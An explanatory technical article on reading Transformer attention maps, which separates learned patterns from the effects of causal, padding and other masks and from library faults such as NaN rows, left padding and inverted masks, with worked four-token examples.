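# Attention maps in Transformers: telling learned patterns from the effects of masking and padding

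## How an attention map is computed and where masks enter

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or an image cut into pieces, using attention, an operation that lets each element draw information from the others. For each element, attention produces a row of weights, one for every element in the sequence. An attention map is a square table of these rows, with each cell coloured according to its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer and examined such maps, many of which seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentences.

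Much of what an attention heatmap shows is unrelated to syntax. The upper half may be blank, so that the rest forms a triangle. The first column may be bright from top to bottom, or a band on the right may be empty. The model may have learned such a pattern, or the pattern may come from a mask that limits which positions can attend to which, from padding added to make the inputs equally long, or from software that recorded the map incorrectly. Knowing how the map is computed helps tell these causes apart.

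### From tokens to weights

The elements of the sequence are tokens, which are words or fragments of words in text and small square patches in an image. The model holds a vector for each token (512 numbers in the original Transformer) and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. A residual connection around each step adds the step's output to its input instead of replacing the input. A token's own vector is therefore carried forward to later layers even when the token's attention weight on itself is close to zero, and the attention map does not show this contribution.

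In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together determine how much weight *i* gives to *j*. Token *i* then receives the value of *j* in proportion to that weight.

The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$. The division keeps scores from growing with $d_k$. If the coordinates of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with the original Transformer's $d_k$ of 64, a typical score before division is about 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the softmax's gradient almost zero.

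The softmax turns a row of scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials in the row. The weights are positive and sum to one.

A head is one such computation with its own three matrices. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head produces its own map. The original Transformer encoder has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 maps for a single sentence.

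### The mask

A mask enters between the scores and the softmax. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, one head computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

where *H* holds the token vectors, *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *M* is the mask. An entry of *M* is 0 where the query may attend to the position and minus infinity where it may not. The softmax output, before the multiplication by *V*, is the attention map.

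Written out for one cell, with $s_{ij}$ for the score, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

Adding 0 to a score leaves it unchanged, while adding minus infinity makes its exponential exactly zero, so a forbidden position gets no weight and adds nothing to the softmax denominator. The smaller denominator increases every remaining weight in the row. If the forbidden positions would together have received a share *F* of the row's weight without the mask, each remaining weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − *F*). The ratios among the allowed positions do not change.

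Programmers often add a large negative number instead of negative infinity. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, gives −10¹⁰ as an example. The result is the same in most rows, because the exponential is so small that the computer stores it as zero.

A weight of exactly zero in an attention map normally reflects a mask, because a softmax can make an allowed weight tiny but never zero. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of masks on this property of the softmax. A weight of 0.0001 reflects a low score instead, but a colour scale shows it as the same dark square as a zero, so the reader needs the unrounded numbers to tell them apart. The inference fails for models that replace the softmax with a function such as ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero and can therefore give an allowed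 position a weight of exactly zero.

Some models add finite numbers to the scores to encode position. One scheme subtracts a fixed amount *m* for each step back in the sequence, so if the query-key scores are equal, each step multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$. Wu and colleagues call this a decay mask, although it doesn't block attention to any position. In the heatmap, the weights fade gradually away from the diagonal, without an edge.

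### Four tokens by hand

The scores below are for one head and four tokens, with a row for each querying token and a column for each attended token. They are chosen so that their exponentials are approximately whole numbers: 0 gives 1, 0.69 gives 2, 1.10 gives 3, 1.39 gives 4 and 1.61 gives 5.

| Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
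| Token 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Token 4 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

For token 2, the exponentials are 2, 2, 1 and 5. They sum to 10, so the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The other rows work the same way.

| No mask | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Token 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
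| Token 3 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Token 4 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With this mask, token 2 can no longer attend to positions 3 and 4, which previously held 0.6 of its attention. Its two remaining weights each grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Causal mask | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
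|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The top-left cell is 1 whatever the scores are, because token 1 can attend only to itself. The average of the first column rises from 0.18 to 0.48, although no score has changed. Only the last row stays the same. If all the scores were equal, each allowed cell in row *i* would be 1/*i*.

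The third map has no causal mask. The text has three tokens, and the fourth token is padding, filler added to match the length of the other sequences in the batch. The padding mask blocks column 4 for every query.

| Padding mask | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0 |
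| Filler | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |

Although the filler's column is empty, its row still contains weights, because the filler has a query like any other token and the softmax spreads that query's attention over the three real tokens. No real token uses the result as long as the mask holds in every layer, but in a heatmap the row looks as meaningful as the rest. Row 3 is identical in the causal and padding maps because both masks remove the same position, so that row alone cannot show which mask was applied.

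Masks combine by addition. A causal model's mask already stops real tokens from attending to padding at the end of the sequence, so adding the padding mask doesn't change their rows of the attention map. If the padding is at the start, the padding mask changes the row of every real token.

In a real model, the scores depend on the mask, unlike the fixed scores in the example. The model learned to compute its queries and keys with the mask in place, and from the second layer on, a different mask would also change the vectors from which it computes the scores. Removing the mask and rescaling the rows therefore cannot recover the "unmasked" map of a deep causal model.

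### The outlines that masks leave

| Mask | Positions open to token *i* | Outline in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None ("fully visible") | all | filled square |
| Padding | all real tokens | empty vertical band over the filler |
| Causal | itself and earlier tokens | filled lower-left triangle |
| Causal sliding window of width *W* | itself and the *W* − 1 tokens before it | band below the diagonal |
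| Prefix of length *P* | the first *P* tokens, itself and all earlier ones | triangle with a filled square in its top-left corner |
| Document | tokens of its own document | blocks along the diagonal: squares, or triangles if the mask is also causal |

Sliding windows save computation on long inputs. *Longformer* (2020) used a two-sided window, with half the width on each side of the token; text generators use the one-sided form in the table. Many recent models mix windowed and full layers, so the outline of the attention map differs between layers. *Olmo 3* (2025) has a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers, but if the prompt is shorter than the window, every layer shows the ordinary triangle. *ZGCM-1* (2026) has a window of 128 tokens in 27 of its 32 layers. In those 27 layers, tokens from the 129th onwards cannot attend to the first token, so the mask is what cuts off a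 bright first column after row 128.

Training can produce a pattern close to a band even without a sliding-window mask. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, heads in the early layers of language models often concentrate their weight near the diagonal. The weights fade gradually at the edges of these learned bands, and the cells outside hold small positive numbers. With a window mask, the weights drop to zero at the same distance from the diagonal in every row long enough to reach it.

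Both the mask and the scores can shape the first column, too. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) describes StreamingLLM, which combines a sliding window with permanent access to about the first three to five tokens. Its mask has a diagonal band and a narrow stripe at the left edge, with a blank region between them. The stripe is there because of the mask, but its brightness also depends on the scores. Other designs make certain tokens global, so that every query can attend to them and they can attend to every token. Each global token produces a full row and a full column that cross on the diagonal.

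The prefix mask suits tasks in which the model receives a complete input before it generates output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 models, illustrates this with English-to-German translation. The instruction and the English sentence form the prefix, and all prefix tokens attend to one another. Each token of the German output attends only to itself and the tokens before it, including the prefix.

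Document masks are used mostly in training. To keep the hardware busy, developers pack several texts into one sequence of fixed length. Under a plain causal mask, tokens can then attend to the unrelated document before their own, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) points out. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) prevents this by setting the mask entry to minus infinity wherever the two tokens come from different documents. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) packs up to 15 pieces of text into rows of 2,048 tokens and puts the filler in its own segment at the end, which document tokens cannot attend to. An attention map made later by running a single text through the finished model will not show any of these blocked regions.

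All these masks are fixed before the model computes any attention scores. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 14 mask patterns, 12 of which are fixed in this way. The other two are block-sparse masks, which keep only the blocks of the map that appear most important for the given input. A zero under a block-sparse mask is harder to interpret, because the mask produced it but the input's content determined which blocks were masked.

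### Which models use which mask

BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text, is the standard example of a bidirectional encoder. Every token may attend to tokens on both sides, so its attention maps ordinarily show only the padding mask. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described the smaller BERT model and OpenAI's first GPT as nearly identical in architecture, except that each token in GPT attends only to its left. A filled upper triangle is therefore normal in BERT but would indicate an error in a causal decoder such as GPT.

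The word "mask" is also confusing because BERT's "masked" language modelling hides words from the model during training. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of those with a special placeholder token. The placeholder has an ordinary column in the attention map, and other tokens can attend to it. Training code also contains loss masks, which leave padding or the prompt out of the error calculation but do not by themselves restrict attention.

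The original Transformer had both kinds of stack, with an encoder that attended to the whole source sentence and a causal decoder. A further set of heads connected the two, taking queries from the decoder and keys from the encoder. The maps of those heads are rectangular when the two sentences differ in length, and they have no masked triangle because every output position can attend to the entire input.

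A text generator also doesn't have to be causal token by token. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) is a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly refining a noisy draft. In the part of its training mask that covers clean text, each block of tokens attends to itself and to all earlier blocks, so the allowed region is shaped like a staircase. Developers can also change the mask of an existing model. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) started from Gemma, a family of causal decoders, and tried both causal and bidirectional attention during fine-tuning. A model's family name is therefore weak evidence about its mask, which depends on the configuration in use.

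Vision Transformers generally let every patch attend to every other, as BERT does with words, so their maps are full squares. The model receives the patches as one sequence, row after row, so in an image of 14 by 14 patches, the patch directly below a given one comes 14 positions later. A head that favours nearby patches therefore produces several parallel diagonals, 14 columns apart. This pattern can look as regular as one produced by a mask, but the cells between the diagonals are not zero, as masked cells would be.

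## What counts as an artefact and what counts as learned

Researchers use the word "artefact" for several different things. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, contrast features learned through training with artefacts of the data or the architecture. Wu and colleagues attribute heavy attention on the first token to the mask, and therefore call it "not arbitrary artifacts". Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, describe the same phenomenon as a by-product of the architecture "rather than a learned strategy", and later as "learned artifacts". A programmer would also use the word for a bright column caused by an indexing error. Some disagreements about whether a pattern is an artefact are therefore only about the word, and three narrower terms help avoid them.

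An implementation fault is a feature of the map that comes from a wrong mask, a library's behaviour or how the weights were recorded. For example, if a causal mask is off by one position, each token can attend to the next, and an extra diagonal appears above the main one.

A structural pattern is one that the mask, the softmax or a fixed position rule produces without training. Some structural patterns hold for every setting of the model's weights. For example, under a causal mask, the cells above the diagonal are always zero and the first token's attention to itself is always 1. Others hold only on average, when the model's weights are random. The main example is that each row is nearly even across the positions the mask allows.

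In an untrained Transformer, each row of the attention map is nearly even, though less so in wider models. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, follow the common practice of drawing the initial query and key matrices from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Suppose each token vector has 768 coordinates with variance 1. Each coordinate of a query or key then has variance 768 × 0.02² ≈ 0.31. With a $d_k$ of 64, the attention scores, after division by 8, also have a standard deviation of about 0.31. A key that scores one standard deviation above the mean gets $e^{0.31}$ ≈ 1.36 times the weight of a key at the mean. In row 100 of a causal map, where perfectly even attention would put 0.01 in each cell, about two thirds of the weights lie between 0.007 and 0.013. In a model 2,048 coordinates wide, the same initialisation gives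 a standard deviation of 0.82 and a ratio of 2.3, so attention is less even.

A learned pattern appears through training and is absent from the same architecture with random weights. For example, in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), small decoders began with uniform attention in every head. Early in training, all the heads converged on the same few informative positions, and the models acquired further patterns in later stages. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such a change to performance. In a one-layer model with eight heads, the attention of two heads became sharply more concentrated during the same training steps in which the error on one part of the task fell to zero.

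### Four counterfactual tests

Each definition implies a claim about what would happen to the pattern if one thing were different.

| Change | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the code, with the same weights and input | pattern disappears | implementation fault |
| | pattern stays | structural or learned pattern |
| Randomise the weights | pattern stays in every random draw | structural, for every setting of the weights |
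| | pattern stays only as an average over draws | structural, on average |
| | pattern disappears | learned pattern |
| Change the mask | pattern moves or disappears | the mask helps to place it; training may still set its strength |
| | pattern stays | the changed part of the mask is not its cause |
| Change the input | pattern follows particular words or images | usually learned |
| | pattern stays at the same positions | structural, or a learned habit about position |

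The test with random weights comes from work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to a model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed re-initialising a network's weights, all at once or one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after.

The result can depend on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues compared several methods on the Pythia language models, including using the original weights from before training and drawing new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the variance-matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained model, and they suspect that the size of the weights explains the difference. Size matters for attention maps too, because larger query and key weights produce larger scores and less even rows. Variance-matched weights show what weights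 of the trained size produce without their learned arrangement, whereas the original weights show what the model started from.

Randomising only part of a network gives weaker evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that randomising the upper layers of an image classifier changed some activation statistics only mildly, so the explanations before and after still resembled each other somewhat. In a Transformer, randomising the upper layers doesn't change the lower layers' attention maps at all, so those maps still reflect everything the lower layers learned.

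Changing a model's mask or input after training shows what the trained weights rely on. Making the same change before training shows what a model would have learned under other conditions, and the two results can differ.

### Hard cases

A bright band along the diagonal is structural if it comes from a decay mask with a penalty of *m* per step. With *m* = 1 and otherwise equal scores, a token far into the sequence gives 0.63 of its attention to itself, 0.23 to the previous token and 0.09 to the one before that. Wu and colleagues prove that if the query and key matrices are bounded in size, every weight stays within constant factors of $e^{-m(i-j)}$, where *i* − *j* is the distance between the tokens. Training can therefore reshape the band within those factors but cannot remove the decay.

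A previous-token head, which gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one, can produce a band that looks the same in a large heatmap. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication that found such heads in the first layer of two-layer models. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found them in the early layers of another trained model by measuring each head's share of attention to the previous token in 64-token passages. A head that spread its attention evenly under a causal mask would score about 6%, averaged over the rows that have a previous token, so only a score well above that suggests learning.

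Randomising the model's weights removes the learned band and leaves the band from the penalty. Removing the penalty removes its band and leaves the learned one, unless the model trained with the penalty and came to depend on it. The unrounded attention weights also help distinguish the two, since the penalty alone puts the peak on the main diagonal, while a previous-token head puts it one cell to the left.

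Changing the input would not distinguish these two bands, because both stay in place whatever the text is. A band that never varies with the input can still be a learned pattern. *Synthesizer* (2020) tests one version of its model that replaces the query-key scores with a table of numbers that does not depend on the tokens. The table started with random values, and training produced a local window much like that of an ordinary Transformer.

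In other cases, the mask determines where a pattern forms and training makes it strong. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of a query item among eight labelled items. In one experiment, the matching item was the first or the last with equal probability. Judging by their retrieval accuracy, networks with a causal mask and no other information about position learned to favour the first item but not the last, while networks with standard position encodings learned to favour both. The training data rewarded both preferences equally, but the causal mask allowed the networks to learn only the preference for the first item. That preference therefore depended on both the data and the mask.

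The residual connection can also influence the patterns that heads learn. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the trained heads gave the main diagonal less weight than the other informative positions. The paper attributes this to the residual connection, which already carries each token's own vector forward, so the heads have less need to attend to it. The dim diagonal is therefore a learned response to a feature of the architecture.

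A third hard case is attention to tokens that carry no useful meaning. The best-known example is the attention sink, a token that receives heavy attention from many queries whatever its meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks form during training, once a model has been optimised effectively on enough data. They are therefore learned by the definition above, although the content of the text doesn't explain them.

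Attention sinks show why it matters whether a test removes a token during training or only afterwards. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, models that always saw a special start token during training lost their sink when run without it. Models trained without the start token still formed a sink, though a slightly weaker one, on whatever token came first. The first result suggests that the sink depends on the start token, while the second suggests that it depends on the first position. Both results make sense if models tend to learn a sink at the first position and come to rely on the start token to form it when that token is always there in training.

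### The argument from untrained models

A common argument holds that a pattern found in an untrained model cannot have been learned. Its steps are:

1. A trained model's attention map shows a certain pattern.
2. The same architecture with random weights shows the same pattern.
3. Random weights contain nothing from the training data, so something other than learning produced the pattern in the untrained model.
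4. The same cause produces the pattern in the trained model, and training contributes nothing to it.
5. Therefore the trained model did not learn the pattern.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain responses using the standard analysis of the time. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the model's activations correlated significantly with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. If a method gives the same result for a trained model and a random one, that result is not evidence of learning. This conclusion is weaker than the one in step 5, that no learning took place.

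Step 2 depends on what counts as the same pattern. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features, and measured how well another language model could explain each feature. In many settings, trained and random models scored about the same. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those from trained models, did not become more complex in deeper layers. Similarly, if a column receives 1.3 times the average weight before training and 60% of all attention afterwards, a faint version of it was already in the same place, and training made it much stronger.

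The main objection is to step 4. The step holds for the zeros above the diagonal, because no setting of the weights could make those cells nonzero. But a pattern that holds only on average depends on the weights, so training could have erased it. If the pattern is still there after training, it may have survived because it did no harm or because it reduced the error, or the model may have learned something else that builds on it. We can't tell which of these happened by looking at the untrained model.

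Traces of initialisation survive training. Li and colleagues trained models from four random starting points on the same text in the same order. Each trained model's internal responses to random input remained detectably correlated with those of its own starting point, but not significantly with those of the others. The study compared hidden representations rather than attention maps, so it makes it plausible that traces of initialisation also persist in attention patterns but does not show this directly.

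Training can also make use of a model's random initial weights. Zhong and Andreas kept all the inner layers of a Transformer random and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into predictions at the output. The model read a list of markers, each followed by a value, then had to return the value for a marker repeated at the end. A two-layer model solved the task perfectly. In its attention maps, each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the repeated marker attended to the right value in the second. When they trained only the output embeddings and left the input embeddings random, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The random layers could already do the retrieval, but training had to find input embeddings that made it work.

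Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze only the query and key matrices, which turn token vectors into attention scores. Their model reached 97% on a similar retrieval task, against 100% for a fully trained one, and developed a previous-token head in its first layer. This head is a learned pattern by the definition above, even though the matrices were frozen, and training changed the vectors they receive.

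Li and colleagues' argument about attention sinks has the same gap at step 4. In an untrained causal model, the first token's attention output varies more than that of later tokens, because later tokens average over many values. When Li and colleagues compensated for this difference throughout training, one version of their small model formed almost no sinks, which is good evidence that the difference contributes to them. But the untrained model still spreads its attention almost evenly, so the heavy attention to the first token must come from training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the training process. A sink can therefore be both a consequence of the architecture and a learned pattern.

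Whether a pattern is learned or an artefact does not determine whether it matters to the model's output. Dong and colleagues also built a model in which a fixed random matrix replaced the attention map in each layer. These matrices were not learned, and they were the model's only means of combining information from different tokens, yet it added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The evidence on whether attention sinks are useful is mixed. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that models with more sinks performed better across comparable training settings, but Li and colleagues' model with almost no sinks predicted text about as well as the ordinary one.

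## Padding and library behaviour that distort the recorded map

Implementation faults are usually easier to test for than structural or learned patterns, so it makes sense to rule them out first. Many come from padding. Others arise because libraries often compute attention differently when a user requests the weights than when the model runs normally.

### Rows for tokens that do not exist

A correct padding mask empties the columns of the padding tokens but leaves their rows filled, as the earlier four-token example showed. The mask starts as a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, and the software copies this list into every row of the map. The repository *ARIN_7102* contains an older version of this code from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library.

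Anyone who plots or averages a map should crop the padding rows first, because they don't represent tokens in the sentence. In the four-token example, the first column averages 0.26 over the three real rows and 0.32 if the filler's row is included. The error grows with the amount of padding. If a program pads a 10-token sentence to 128 tokens, 118 of the 128 rows in the average, or 92%, belong to filler.

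Padding rows can also resemble a real pattern. All padding tokens start with the same token vector and differ only in position, so their queries tend to be similar. Similar queries produce similar rows, which together look like vertical stripes. A reader could easily mistake the brightest stripe for an attention sink.

No correct value exists for a padding row, so a library update can change it without changing anything for the real tokens. The forum thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* seems to describe such a case. A user had built a classifier on DistilGPT-2, a small text generator, and got different scores for the same input after upgrading the library. The outputs for the real tokens seemed unchanged, but those for the padding had changed, and the classifier evidently used both.

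The safest way to crop padding from an attention map is to apply the attention mask given to the model (ones for real tokens, zeros for padding) to both rows and columns. Cropping by token ID is riskier because some models reuse the end-of-text token as padding, so the crop would also remove a real end-of-text token.

### Left padding under a causal mask

Padding can go on either side of the text. Text generators usually need it on the left because they produce the next token from the last position in the sequence, and padding on the right would occupy that position. Under a causal mask, left padding creates rows in which every position is masked.

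When a sequence has two padding tokens followed by two real ones, the padding tokens have no positions to attend to. The causal mask limits the first token to position 1 and the second to positions 1 and 2, and the padding mask blocks both positions.

| Allowed positions | Filler 1 | Filler 2 | Real 1 | Real 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Filler 2 | no | no | no | no |
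| Real 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Real 2 | no | no | yes | yes |

With the scores from the earlier example, the rows for the real tokens are well defined. The third row is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the fourth is 0, 0, 0.333, 0.667. The first two rows depend entirely on how the code handles a row in which every position is masked.

| Treatment of an empty row | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity in every cell | undefined | undefined |
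| The same large negative number in every cell | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Two large negative masks added together | 0.333, 0, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Mask lifted for that row | 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Row set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Filler attends to itself | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

If the mask value is minus infinity, every exponential in a fully masked row is zero, and so is their sum. The softmax then divides zero by zero and returns NaN ("not a number") in every cell of the row. Most plotting programs leave these cells blank.

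NaN also spreads to the real tokens. The first layer outputs NaN for the filler, so the filler's value vector in the second layer is also NaN. The real tokens give it a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is NaN, so their outputs become NaN too. Gradients have the same problem, as a reply in the forum thread *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values* explains.

If the code replaces every forbidden score with **a large negative number** such as −10⁹, the row contains four equal scores, and the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.25, including the two real tokens in the filler's future. In the discussion thread *Nothing to attend to after combining the causal mask and the padding*, a developer describes using −10⁹ in a left-padded version of the Qwen3 model to avoid the division by zero.

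If the code adds the number instead, the result depends on its size. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a constant added to the whole row cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ij} - C)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} - C)} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

In exact arithmetic, the row would therefore show the weights the token would have without a mask. The even row comes from rounding. Near 10⁹, numbers in the usual 32-bit format are 64 apart, so adding a score of 1.39 to −10⁹ gives −10⁹ again. Near 10,000 they are only about 0.001 apart, so a constant of −10,000 preserves the differences between scores almost exactly, and the first row comes out close to 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5.

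Adding separate causal and padding masks gives another result. In the first row, both masks forbid position 2, so it gets −2 × 10⁹, while the other positions each get −10⁹ from one mask. The softmax therefore divides all the weight among the other three.

Some attention implementations return zeros for an empty row, one in which every position is masked. Many libraries now use fused kernels, programs that carry out all the steps of attention at once and never store the whole map. *Update FlexAttention with masking semantic* describes how this works in FlexAttention, a tool for custom attention patterns in the neural-network library PyTorch. The kernel adds up the exponentials as it goes and divides by the total at the end. For an empty row the total is zero, so the code replaces it with 1, and the output is 0 divided by 1, which is 0. ONNX's *Attention.md*, part of the specification of a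 format for moving models between programs, also requires zeros, both for the output and for the attention weights if the user asks to inspect them.

### What PyTorch and Hugging Face do with empty rows

PyTorch's main attention function, scaled dot-product attention (SDPA), used to return NaN for an empty row and now returns zeros. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax* explains the change. The developers originally chose NaN over a row of equal weights, partly because it was easier to implement. Some people also argued that users could cut the affected rows out of the result, but this fixes only the output, not the gradients. In PyTorch's example, the gradient of the discarded row is still NaN. The developers switched to zeros after fused kernels made it possible to return them with little extra computation.

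The change applies only to attention. PyTorch's ordinary softmax still returns NaN for a row of minus infinities, so hand-written attention code still has the old problem. Outside the fused kernels, the new method computes the softmax as before and then replaces any NaN with zero. PyTorch acknowledges that this would also hide a NaN caused by an infinite score, so a row of zeros for a real token may be a sign of numerical overflow.

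According to a comment in Hugging Face's *masking utils* (2025), PyTorch versions before 2.5 had a bug affecting fully masked rows, and the code avoids it by letting such a row attend to every position. According to the comment, this doesn't change the final result, which is true for the real tokens as long as the padding mask hides the filler from them. However, the filler's row then contains weights that depend on the scores and include future positions. This is probably the most misleading treatment for a reader of the map, because the row looks normal.

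The code includes a switch to skip this workaround for "eager" attention, the plain implementation that computes and stores the whole map. For eager attention, the older Hugging Face code in *ARIN_7102* fills the forbidden cells with the lowest number the format can hold, about −3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits, so a fully masked row ends up with equal weights. PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune avoids fully masked rows. In the example in PyTorch's *torchtune.generation.get causal mask from padding mask*, each padding token may attend to itself, so the mask has a 1 on the diagonal for that token.

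The library version alone can therefore make two maps of the same model and text differ in their first rows. Cropping the padding removes the difference unless a NaN has spread.

### Masks that do not mask

A mask can also fail for real tokens, for example when the code applies it after the softmax. The code then computes weights over all positions and sets the forbidden ones to zero without rescaling the rest. With the scores from the four-token example and a causal mask, the second row becomes 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 instead of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. The early rows of the map look too dim. The top-left cell, which must be 1 under a causal mask, is 0.125, and the row sums are 0.125, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives the correct map for this layer, because the mask does not change the ratios among the allowed positions. This does not correct later layers if the model used the faulty weights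 to compute its outputs.

Another fault is a mask constant that is too small in magnitude. If the code adds −10 to forbidden scores, a forbidden token that scores the same as an allowed one gets only 0.00005 times its weight, and the map looks right. But if the forbidden token scores 8 points higher, it gets $e^{8-10}$ ≈ 0.14 times the weight, or about 12% of the attention if there is one allowed position. The map then shows scattered faint cells in the forbidden region, in the columns of tokens with high scores. To produce an exact zero in 32-bit arithmetic, the constant's magnitude has to exceed the largest gap between a forbidden score and an allowed one by a little over 100.

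A more common version of this fault comes from mixing up two conventions. In a padding list, 1 means "attend" and 0 means "ignore". In an additive mask, which the code adds to the scores, 0 means "attend" and minus infinity means "ignore". Hugging Face's *Attention backends* warns against using the padding list's ones and zeros in an additive mask, where they exclude nothing. They only raise each allowed position's score by 1, so if the original scores are equal, an allowed position gets just 2.7 times the weight of a forbidden one. In the first row of a four-token causal map, the weights would then be 0.475 for the token itself and 0.175 for each of the three future tokens. The heatmap shows a slightly brighter triangle on a filled square. A mask of true and false values has the same effect in eager attention, since PyTorch treats "true" as 1 when it adds the mask to the scores.

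The meaning of "true" in a mask also varies. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* notes that "true" marks a position to attend to in that function but a padding position to ignore in the older MultiheadAttention module. If a programmer moves a padding mask from one to the other without inverting it, every token attends only to the padding, so the map is bright in the padding columns and empty elsewhere. If the input has no padding, the same mistake blocks every position.

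Hugging Face's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* describes this mistake in the code for Meta's Llama 4 model. The code converted an additive mask into true and false values, turning 0 into "false" and every other number into "true", which swapped the allowed and forbidden positions. Under such a mask, each token attends only to later tokens, so the triangle appears above the diagonal and the last row has no allowed position.

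### Shifted positions, dropout and averaged heads

Left padding can change the position numbers of the real tokens. If two padding tokens come before two real ones, a model that counts from the left gives the real tokens positions 2 and 3 instead of 0 and 1. The code in the forum thread *Left padded transformer input with causal mask* corrects this by counting only real tokens. For the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 marks padding, the running total is 0, 0, 1, 2. Subtracting 1 gives −1, −1, 0, 1, and the code then replaces the two −1s with an arbitrary valid position.

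The effect of a position shift depends on how the model encodes position. If the model learned a separate vector for each position, the shift changes the queries and keys, and therefore the map. If the scores depend only on the distance between tokens, as with the rotary encoding that many recent language models use, shifting all the tokens by the same amount leaves the map unchanged, apart from rounding. The fault leaves the outline of the mask and the row sums intact, and shows only as a change in the map when the amount of padding changes.

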